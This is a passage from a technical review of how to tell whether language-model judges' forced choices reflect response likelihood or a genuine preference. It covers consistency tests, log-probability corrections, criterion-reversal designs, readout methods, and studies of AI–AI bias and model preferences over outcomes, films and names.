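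A model that approved everything would pass a naive version of this test. The researchers therefore asked for wrong answers as well as right ones in some tasks, and in others had the model choose between two options in random order. Guessing gives about 50%. These are the consistency rates in percent, from runs in June 2023:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
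| Changing one number in an equation to reach a target | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Writing in a persona that conflicts with the task | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia questions | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting a sentence in a given style | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |

In the trivia task, the model writes one right and one misleading answer to a question, then tries to pick the right one. GPT-4 wrote both of its answers, so authorship cannot explain its 95.3% accuracy. Likelihood might explain it, because a model that can answer the question correctly usually also assigns the right answer a higher probability as a reply to the question.

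The test can count a model as inconsistent even when its evaluation is correct. For example, a model may try to make a sentence funnier, fail, and then correctly pick the original as the funnier one. The inconsistency rate also compares the evaluation with only one sampled text, which gives much less information than the likelihoods of two fixed answers.

Training can also reduce inconsistency. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on its own consistent examples, which raised its average consistency rate from 60% to over 90%. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to rank its yes/no verdicts in the same order as its answer probabilities. The correlation on the category task rose from 0.76 to 0.94, with only a small loss in verdict accuracy. How closely choice tracks likelihood thus depends partly on training, so a value measured for one model may not hold for another.

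In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues examined longer answers, and found weak correlations between total log-probability and yes/no verdicts. They then corrected the log-probability by subtracting either the answer's log-probability without any prompt or its log-probability when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. The correlations were as follows:

| Likelihood score | Following instructions | Writing programs | Naming category members |
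|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Minus log-probability without a prompt | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Minus log-probability as a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Subtracting the log-probability without a prompt lowered the correlation for programs, although the paper states that both corrections help on every task. On the other two tasks, much of the apparent mismatch between verdicts and likelihoods came from how common the text was. One instruction task required an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, and a short email without them was more probable than one that complied. Across the candidate emails, verdicts and uncorrected likelihoods correlated at −0.24, and subtracting the log-probability without a prompt raised the correlation to 0.64. A researcher who used only uncorrected likelihoods would have reported that the model tended to endorse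 answers it was less likely to write.

### From dissociation to a distinct preference

The argument that a dissociation reveals a preference distinct from likelihood has these steps:

1. The judge's choice depends on the answers themselves and not on their order or labels.
2. The likelihood measure is accurate, so the two answers really are equally probable, or the judge really picked the less probable one.
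3. Something other than response likelihood therefore influenced the choice.
4. That influence is a preference for some property of the answer's content, and not another surface cue, the stated criterion or a difference between evaluation and generation.

A researcher can test the first premise by swapping orders and labels, though few pairs may keep the same winner. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study changed the winner in more than half of their pairs, so any steady choices came from an unrepresentative minority. The second premise is harder to establish because noise in the perplexities can look like an effect beyond likelihood. A researcher can at least expose the most fragile cases by checking whether choices and likelihood still diverge after switching from mean to total log-probability and after rewording the answers' openings.

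If both premises are true, the third step follows. This conclusion is modest because "something other than response likelihood" could be another probability that the same model computes. For instance, the judge might favour the answer whose probability rose most in preference training, even if that answer is still less probable than the other.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and the grammar studies give reason not to assume that step. Larger models often judge sentences correctly even when they assign the wrong sentence a higher likelihood, and nobody would explain this as a preference for correctly placed emphasis. The models were asked which sentence fits, and they had enough information to tell. People likewise understand regional words that they never use. A gap between evaluation and generation is therefore ordinary, and calling it a preference requires more evidence.

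Varying the prompt could provide such evidence. If a judge favours answers that recommend caution, a researcher can ask it which answer is more accurate, then which is more useful, then which is more interesting, using pairs where caution has no bearing on any of these. If the judge still favours caution under all three criteria and after several rewordings of the answers, the tendency is hard to attribute to the criterion or to particular words.

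### From association to mere familiarity

The opposite inference starts from judges that do pick more probable answers, and concludes that they merely favour familiar text. It needs premises of its own:

1. The judge picks an answer more often when it is the more probable one.
2. No common cause, such as quality or the judge's beliefs, accounts for this.
3. The relevant likelihoods are the judge's own, rather than how predictable the text is to language models in general.
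4. The judge favours probable text whatever the prompt asks for.

Several studies support the first premise for ordinary judging. A more serious problem is that a common cause could explain the correlation. In the 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues, shared correctness accounted for part of the correlation on the category task. The correlation was weaker among right answers alone and weaker still, at 0.45, among wrong ones. The correlation that remains within each group could still come from beliefs, since some right answers are better known than others.

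Song and colleagues provide the closest test of the third premise. If a model's judgements draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. Because similar models have similar probabilities, the researchers adjusted for similarity. Their 21 models included nearly identical copies of OLMo trained from different random starting points.

A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than those of its near-copies. After adjustment for similarity, its judgements matched the probabilities of unrelated models slightly better than its own. The same was true when the models chose the next word of a text, including texts made of nonsense sentences or random words. These results fit the idea that judgements and probabilities share a cause, such as knowledge of grammar common to the models, better than the idea that the judge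 compares its own likelihoods.

The result does not refute the familiarity account of self-preference. Two sentences that differ in one word leave little room for the characteristic phrasing that should make a model's own chat answers unusually probable to it. Song and colleagues also caution that their result is null and that larger closed models might behave differently. A pairwise judging study could make the same comparison by testing whether a judge's choices follow its own likelihood gaps more closely than they follow a near-copy's.

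### Changing the criterion

We can test the familiarity argument's fourth premise by keeping two answers fixed and changing what the judging prompt asks for. For example, a judge might compare two correct answers to "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" Answer 1 is clear and conventional, with a mean log-probability of −0.6. Answer 2 takes an unexpected approach and is harder to follow, with a mean of −1.4. These likelihoods are conditioned only on the question, so changing the judging prompt doesn't affect them.

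Now imagine a judge that only compares these likelihoods, and another that follows the criterion:

| Request | Judge that compares likelihoods | Judge that follows the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |
| Which answer is clearer? | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |
| Which answer is more surprising? | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |

The request for the more surprising answer reveals a difference between the judges that the first two requests do not. Most evaluations use only requests like the first two.

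A real judge may partly follow the criterion and partly favour one answer whatever the criterion is. Suppose answer 2 is the more surprising one, the judge has a fixed lean of 0.4 in log-odds towards answer 1, and asking about surprise adds 1.5 towards the answer that fits the request. Asked for the more surprising answer, the judge has log-odds of 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1 for answer 1 and picks it 25% of the time. Asked for the less surprising answer, it has log-odds of 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 for answer 1 and picks it 87% of the time. The choice reverses, as it would for a judge that only follows the criterion, but half the sum of the two log-odds recovers the lean of 0.4. This works like averaging over the two orders of presentation. The lean could reflect likelihood, length or anything else that does not depend on the request, so a researcher would check across many pairs whether it grows with the likelihood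 gap.

A reversal also doesn't prove that likelihood has no role. Surprising text is largely improbable text, so a judge asked for the more surprising answer could compare likelihoods and pick the less likely one. Requests that have little to do with predictability, such as asking which answer gives more examples, avoid this problem.

The judge might also compare how likely it would be to write each answer if asked for a surprising one. In the 2026 study by Rodriguez and colleagues, correcting scores by subtracting the log-probability of an answer as a wrong answer raised the correlation on all three tasks, which shows that a likelihood conditional on a criterion can carry information about verdicts. A reversal therefore rules out a fixed comparison of likelihoods given the question alone, but not every use of likelihood.

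A judge that keeps its choice may not have understood the request, which is a real risk with small models. To check for this, the researcher should first include pairs where the criterion has an obvious answer, such as a plain sentence and a joke when the request is for the funnier text. GPT-4's 94.3% on the style task shows it could already handle such requests in 2023.

In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated seven difficult sentences from 1 (totally ungrammatical) to 7 (fully acceptable), then rated them again as professional linguists would. Its rating of "Rats rats rat rat rats", which is technically grammatical, rose from 2 to 7, while its ratings of two sentences with a simple agreement error stayed at 2. If ratings above the midpoint count as "grammatical", GPT-4o matched the verdicts linguists had proposed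 on two sentences the first time and five the second.

The sentences did not change, so their likelihood under a neutral prompt could not have caused the shift. However, GPT-4o did not always apply the new standard accurately. It raised "The student the teacher the school had hired saw Kelly" from 5 to 7, although the sentence lacks a verb. The instruction may have led it to rate any convoluted sentence as technically grammatical. Seven ratings of single sentences also differ greatly from pairwise judging, but the design would transfer easily.

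Some criteria have no obvious counterpart in likelihood. Hu and Levy mention the question of which of two sentences is more plausible but less well-formed. A likelihood combines plausibility and form into one number, whereas a researcher can prompt a judge to reward one and penalize the other.

### Label probabilities and written answers

All these tests depend on how the researcher reads the judge's choice. A first-token readout uses the probability of each label as the first token of the reply. A written-answer readout lets the model finish its reply and records which answer it names. The two can give different results. Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.06, "B" 0.04 and the word "I" 0.90. The choice score in that order is 0.6 for answer A, but it uses only a tenth of the total probability, and a reply that begins with "I" may continue "I would choose B".

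*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readouts badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, especially where models were likely to refuse. First-token readouts were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token readouts to changes in the questions. The two were about equally robust only where they matched, as they did for Mistral, one of the models tested. Current judges may follow formatting instructions better than these models did, and a study can easily check by comparing the two readouts on a sample.

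Label probabilities can be useless in a model that no longer follows instructions. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the web pages that individual people had visited, using plain next-token training with no practice in answering questions. On control questions with four options, choosing by label probability then did no better than chance, while choosing by the likelihood of each option's text was correct 70% to 72% of the time. Choices read from such a model's labels would appear unrelated to likelihood, but only because the model could not express a choice through a letter.

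Likelihood readouts also need checking. When Wigbels and colleagues scored the options on a knowledge test by mean log-probability, the trained copies appeared to match their own person's answers 5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. After a correction for how probable each option was following a neutral prompt, the difference was −0.8 points and no longer significant.

Even a one-word reply can look different depending on how it is measured. An earlier study reported that language models made errors on puzzles that presented a sentence such as "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary", added another statement, and then asked whether Mary was kissed. Goldberg and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that Llama-2-70B gave to the intended and unintended replies, and found that the intended reply scored higher on every item.

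The readout should depend on what the researcher wants to know. A developer who ranks models by written verdicts should study those verdicts, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. Choice scores add information about close calls if the labels receive nearly all the probability and usually match the written verdict. Response likelihood is the right measure of what a model tends to write. Song and colleagues warn against treating prompted replies as a measure of the linguistic knowledge a model uses to generate text. Pasternak answers that language models both generate and interpret text, loosely as people produce and comprehend language, and that neither measure needs to be the true one. Pasternak's view is more useful for research on judges, because a judge's verdicts matter in practice whether or not they reflect how it writes.

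### Reasoning before the verdict

When a judge reasons before it chooses, the first token begins the reasoning and is of little use for predicting the verdict. The label probability at the end depends on the reasoning text, so the overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the texts the judge might write.

After writing out its reasoning, a judge model often assigns nearly all the probability to one label. In ten runs, it might give A a probability of 0.99 seven times and 0.01 three times. The average is about 0.70, but any single run gives 0.99 or 0.01, so a researcher who reads the label probabilities after only one run would overestimate how consistently the judge chooses that label.

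Reasoning before choosing can also weaken or strengthen the link between a judge's choices and likelihood. If the judge solves the problem first, it may reject a fluent wrong answer that it would otherwise have picked, which weakens the link. But its choices may follow likelihood more closely if it reasons from the same mistaken belief that shaped its own answer. Hu and Levy note that models may do better on prompted judgements when they write out their reasoning first, but they did not test this.

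To test whether likelihood influences the verdict, a researcher should measure the likelihood of both answers given only the question, before the judge compares them. Likelihoods measured after the judge's reasoning would agree with the verdict almost automatically, because both depend on what the judge concluded. For example, if the reasoning concludes that the war ended in 1648, any answer with that date becomes more probable. The researcher should then relate the difference in likelihood between the two answers to verdicts averaged over several reasoning texts. Running the same pairs with and without reasoning would show whether the slope of that relationship changes.

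### Result patterns and next tests

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Steady choice at equal measured likelihood | The measured gap does not explain this choice | Use another likelihood measure, reword both answers and match their length |
| Steady choice of the less probable answer | The judge does not simply pick the more probable answer | Find the tokens that create the gap and rewrite them |
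| No relation across pairs with narrow gaps | Nothing definite about the effect of likelihood | Add pairs with wide gaps in both directions |
| No relation across pairs with wide, reliable gaps | Any average effect of likelihood is small | Analyse each judge separately and allow for a curve |
| Label probabilities and written verdicts disagree | The choice score does not represent the judge's verdicts | Repeat the analysis with written verdicts |
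| Choices rise with likelihood | Likelihood predicts the choices | Adjust for correctness and belief, and compare the judge's own likelihoods with a near-copy's |
| Same choice under opposite criteria | The judge has a fixed lean or cannot follow the request | Include pairs where the criterion has an obvious answer |
| Opposite choices under opposite criteria | A fixed comparison of likelihoods given the question does not determine the choice | Average the two log-odds and relate the result to the likelihood gap |
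| Relation with likelihood changes when the judge reasons first | Reasoning alters how verdicts relate to likelihood | Average over several reasoning texts, with likelihoods scored from the question alone |

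## Likelihood in findings about what models prefer

Researchers also use forced choices to make claims about the models themselves, for example that models prefer text by other models or value some outcomes more than others. Likelihood could produce these results too. When a model chooses between two texts, researchers can measure the likelihood of each as before. When it chooses between films, names or events, they first have to decide what corresponds to response likelihood.

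### Descriptions by models and by people

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) asked whether models favour items described by a language model. It adapted a design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. A model called the selector sees two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model, and must choose an item, such as a product to recommend to a client. Both descriptions refer to the same item, so a consistent preference must come from the text.

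The study used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film plots. Five models both wrote descriptions of the items and acted as selectors. The selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for the selectors and 29% for the human judges.

An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), explains how the researchers tried to make the comparison fair. GPT-4 reduced each human product description to a list of facts without the promotional language, and the models wrote their descriptions from that list. As a selector, GPT-4 chose its own text 88% of the time when the prompt had asked for an attractive description and 87% when it had not. For abstracts, the prompt set a target length because the models otherwise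 wrote two to three times as much as the human authors.

The human choices provide a rough quality baseline. In the 2024 version, the judges were research assistants rather than real customers, and they could state no preference. They made only 214 choices about GPT-4's product descriptions. They chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so the selectors' preference for those abstracts may reflect quality. Laurito and colleagues therefore inferred bias only for products, and acknowledged that even there models might be better shoppers than people.

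### The own-model premium

A selector might favour text by any language model, or its own text in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated these possibilities using the study's public records, which contain 21,828 valid trials. For each kind of item, the results form a five-by-five table, with a row for each model that wrote descriptions (the generator) and a column for each selector. Let y_ij be the share of trials in which selector j chose generator i's text over the human text. The model is

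y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here μ is the overall level, a_i is the appeal of generator i's text to all selectors, and b_j is selector j's general leaning towards model-written text. The bracket equals 1 when a selector judges its own text and 0 otherwise, and e_ij is the remaining variation. The coefficient γ is the own-model premium, which in a complete table equals the average share for selectors' own texts minus the average share for other models' texts.

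| Items | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Premium | p | Smallest detectable premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Film plots | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

To calculate the p-values, Żatuchin reassigned the selectors' identities in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of these, the pooled premium was at least as large as the real one, which gives p = 0.14. The last column shows the size of premium that the test would detect 80% of the time. The 95% interval for the pooled premium runs from −0.008 to 0.046, so selectors may favour their own text by a few percentage points. By comparison, they chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than humans did.

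A regression on individual trials would have been misleading. Its pooled own-model coefficient was 3.9 standard errors above zero, but the variance of the shares in the table was about four times what independent trials would produce. GPT-3.5's choices between film summaries were especially unstable. In three runs with GPT-4's summaries, it chose GPT-4's text 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while its invalid replies rose from 22 to 142.

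Position bias was also strong, but removing choices that depended on order barely changed the average own-model difference in the four rows where Żatuchin could check. The findings apply to five models from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in the question, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

Żatuchin found a much larger premium, 0.148, in data from Tan and colleagues, whose four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. A passage that a model wrote to answer a question is likely to match the answer the model would give without it, so this premium may reflect that agreement. This is less likely with product descriptions based on the same facts.

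### Shared taste and shared likelihood

Likelihood could still explain the results even without a clear own-model premium. Language models are trained on overlapping text and often assign the higher probability to the same passage in a pair. If all five selectors assign higher probability to GPT-4's descriptions than to human ones, and all favour more probable text, they will all favour GPT-4's descriptions.

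This explanation only works if selectors assign their own product descriptions only slightly higher probability than other models' descriptions. The product shares of 78.8% and 77.5% correspond to log-odds of 1.31 and 1.24. If these log-odds were proportional to the average likelihood gap between the model's text and the human text, that gap would be about 6% larger for a selector's own text. The upper end of the interval for products would allow a gap about 27% larger. Awuni and colleagues found a much larger difference between model families for chat answers, but descriptions based on a shared list of facts may differ less.

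Similar preference training could also lead all five models to favour the same things, such as complete, well-organised descriptions. Choice counts alone cannot distinguish this effect from the effect of likelihood.

Neither the 2024 experiments nor Żatuchin's re-analysis measured the likelihood of the texts. Researchers could measure it with the three open-weight selectors, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, by scoring every description under each selector with the same list of facts placed before it. They could then add the likelihood gap to Żatuchin's model. If likelihood explains the shared preference, this should shrink the differences between generators, and selectors should usually choose the human description when it is more probable.

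Researchers could also give the selectors two human-written descriptions of the same product. Model authorship could not then explain a preference for the more probable one. Human choices on the same pairs would help show whether the more probable description was also better.

Adding models would improve the precision of the own-model premium estimate more than adding trials would. With five models, increasing the trials per cell from 200 to 1,000 would raise the chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 from 66% to 81%. Eight models with 200 trials per cell would give an 86% chance.

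### Counterparts of likelihood for items and outcomes

When a model chooses between things rather than answers, at least three quantities could play the part of response likelihood:

- The naming rate is how often the model mentions an item in reply to an open request, such as "Name a film".
- The wording probability is the likelihood of the exact text that describes an option.
- The label prior is the probability that the model gives to "A" or "B" whatever the options are.

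The naming rate is a property of the item, while the wording probability depends on how the researcher describes it. *The Godfather* and "the 1972 film about the Corleone family" refer to the same film but have different wording probabilities. Showing each pair in both orders, or assigning labels at random, balances out the label prior but does not control for the naming rate or wording probability.

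A model may also name an item often because it prefers that item. Adjusting for the naming rate would then remove part of the preference the researcher wants to measure. A neutral request such as "Name a film" reduces this problem compared with "Name your favourite film", but the model might still tend to name films it prefers.

### Choices that fit a utility function

*Utility Engineering* claims that language models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models grow. It had 23 models choose between pairs from a set of 500 described outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". It then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

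P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

The procedure swaps the order of the options, which addresses the label prior. It doesn't control for naming rate or wording probability, and coherent choices don't make up for this. Suppose three outcomes have wording log-probabilities of −12, −15 and −20, and a model always picks the more probable text. Its choices contain no cycles and fit a utility function perfectly, even though they depend only on the wording's probability.

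Choices involving lotteries, which *Utility Engineering* also studies, could provide a better test. Suppose a model assigns one outcome a utility of 10 and another a utility of 2. A lottery with an equal chance of each has an expected utility of 6, and increasing the chance of the better outcome to 90% raises this to 9.2. Only two numbers in the option's text change, so the probability the model assigns to that text should change little. If the model's choices respond to the new odds as expected utility predicts, the text's probability is unlikely to explain them.

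*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* provides indirect evidence about likelihood. It presents each pair in both orders, with four prompt wordings and random identifiers instead of fixed labels. It does not control for naming rate or wording probability, but it tests whether any single score per item, plus independent noise, could explain the choices. Such an explanation would require that if item i beats j 70% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time, i beats k at least 70% of the time.

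Nearly all combinations of model and dataset broke this rule more than expected by chance. In the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A fixed naming rate or wording probability is also a single score, so neither can fully explain these choices. The result also counts against a single stable preference, but likelihood could still be one of several influences.

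### Films, names and numbers

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, controlled for an approximate measure of how often people discuss each film. Eight models each made 20,000 comparisons between films, presented in random order, from a set of 200. The set included 80 films with critical acclaim but no major box-office success, 80 with the reverse, and 40 with both. The films with only critical acclaim beat those with only commercial success in 66% to 88% of their direct comparisons, depending on the model, even though the median film had about 26,000 IMDb votes in the acclaimed group and about 313,000 in the commercial group.

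The researchers used IMDb votes as a measure of public visibility. When they controlled only for the films' era, films with acclaim alone scored 0.14 standard deviations below films with both kinds of success. When they also controlled for votes, films with acclaim alone scored 0.64 standard deviations above. Including the number of Wikipedia revisions changed this to 0.54. Visibility was itself associated with stronger preference, but it does not fully explain the models' preference for acclaimed films.

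Votes are an imperfect substitute for the naming rate. A model asked to name a great film may produce *Yojimbo* more often than *Cars 2* because critics' lists mention it, regardless of how many votes each film has. Jee and Shaw did not adjust for the probability of the titles either. They found that three ways of asking about the model's own taste gave similar rankings (correlations of 0.84 to 0.88), while asking which film to recommend to a general audience gave a very different one (about 0.26 to 0.31). Because the titles were the same throughout, a fixed probability for each title cannot explain both rankings.

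Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, tested five models on first names, numbers and fictional cities, using both orders and 50 versions of the question. A name's overall frequency in the US census had almost no relation to the choices, with the more common name winning 45% to 52% of the time. Names more popular among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, while those more popular among babies born in 1960 won 34% to 42%. Overall frequency therefore doesn't explain the choices, but how often a model suggests a name might, since a model asked for baby names could mostly suggest recent favourites.

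The larger of two numbers won 70% to 79% of the time. Small numbers are generally more common in text, so frequency alone would probably predict the opposite. Some other results depended on the analysis. For example, multiples of ten won only 37% of their comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. But when Blumer and colleagues compared pairs whose other features were kept as constant as possible, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31% to 35% relative to the baseline.

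For cities, the researchers had a more direct counterpart of the naming rate, which was the order in which Gemini 2.5 Flash named the cities when it generated the list. They could test whether models preferred the cities it named first. The paper reports that the Gemini models preferred categories of cities from later in the list, and that Gemini 3 Flash slightly preferred earlier cities within a category. But elsewhere it describes a general preference for earlier cities. A single list also gives only an order, not a rate, and this one reflects only the model that wrote it.

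| Study | Order and labels | Naming rate | Wording probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility Engineering* | Both orders | No control | No control |
| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | Both orders and random identifiers | No control | No control |
| Jee and Shaw | Random order | Partial, through IMDb votes and Wikipedia revisions | No control |
| Blumer and colleagues | Both orders | Partial, through name popularity and list position | No direct control |

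### A preferred item that the model also names more often

Suppose a model chooses octopuses over tapirs 80% of the time, averaged over both orders of the options. When a researcher asks it 1,000 times to name an animal, it says "octopus" 60 times and "tapir" twice. The model may prefer octopuses, or it may choose them because they come up more often in text. It may also name octopuses more often because it prefers them.

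The naming ratio of 30 to 1 is uncertain. An expected count from about 0.2 to 7 could plausibly produce two mentions of tapirs, so the true ratio might be closer to 8 to 1 or 250 to 1. With an open-weight model, the researcher could read the probability of each name instead of counting mentions, adding together variants such as "octopus" and "an octopus".

The first comparison applies the test of opposite criteria by asking which animal the model likes less. The original choice of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39 in favour of octopuses. As before, half the sum of the two log-odds gives the general lean, and half the difference gives the preference:

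| Octopus chosen as the animal liked less | General lean towards octopus | Preference for octopus |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 1.24 |

In the first case, the model mostly picks octopuses regardless of the question, as it would if familiarity determined its choice. In the second, its choice mostly depends on the question. This suggests a preference, although the model might also be repeating common opinions about the two animals.

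The researcher can then compare many pairs of animals to see how strongly choices follow naming rates. The natural logarithm of 30 is 3.4. If each unit of the log naming ratio adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing an animal, the model should choose octopuses 80% of the time, which matches the result. If each unit adds only 0.1, the predicted rate is 58%, and something else must explain the rest. Pairs with similar naming rates are especially useful, as are pairs in which the model chooses the animal it rarely names.

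To test the effect of wording, the researcher can replace the names with several descriptions of each animal. If the model prefers "an eight-armed sea animal" to "a rainforest animal with a short trunk", even when the tapir's description is the more probable text, then neither the name "octopus" nor the probability of the wording is likely to be the cause. The model may still recognise the animals, so how often it names each one could still influence its choice. Using invented animals with the same properties and unfamiliar names would help reduce this influence.

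Forced choices can also be compared with answers to open questions. If the model names octopuses 30 times as often as tapirs whether it is asked for any animal, one it likes, or one it dislikes, the naming rate is little evidence of preference. If the ratio instead rises to 120 for animals it likes and falls to 5 for animals it dislikes, the open answers support the model's forced choices.

The researcher could also have the model rate each animal separately, so that neither competes with the other. Disagreement between these ratings and the paired choices would not be enough to show that likelihood affected the choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Estimates for single items often implied different price gaps than estimates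 for pairs. The researcher would therefore need to check, across many pairs of animals, whether the disagreement grows with the difference in naming rate.
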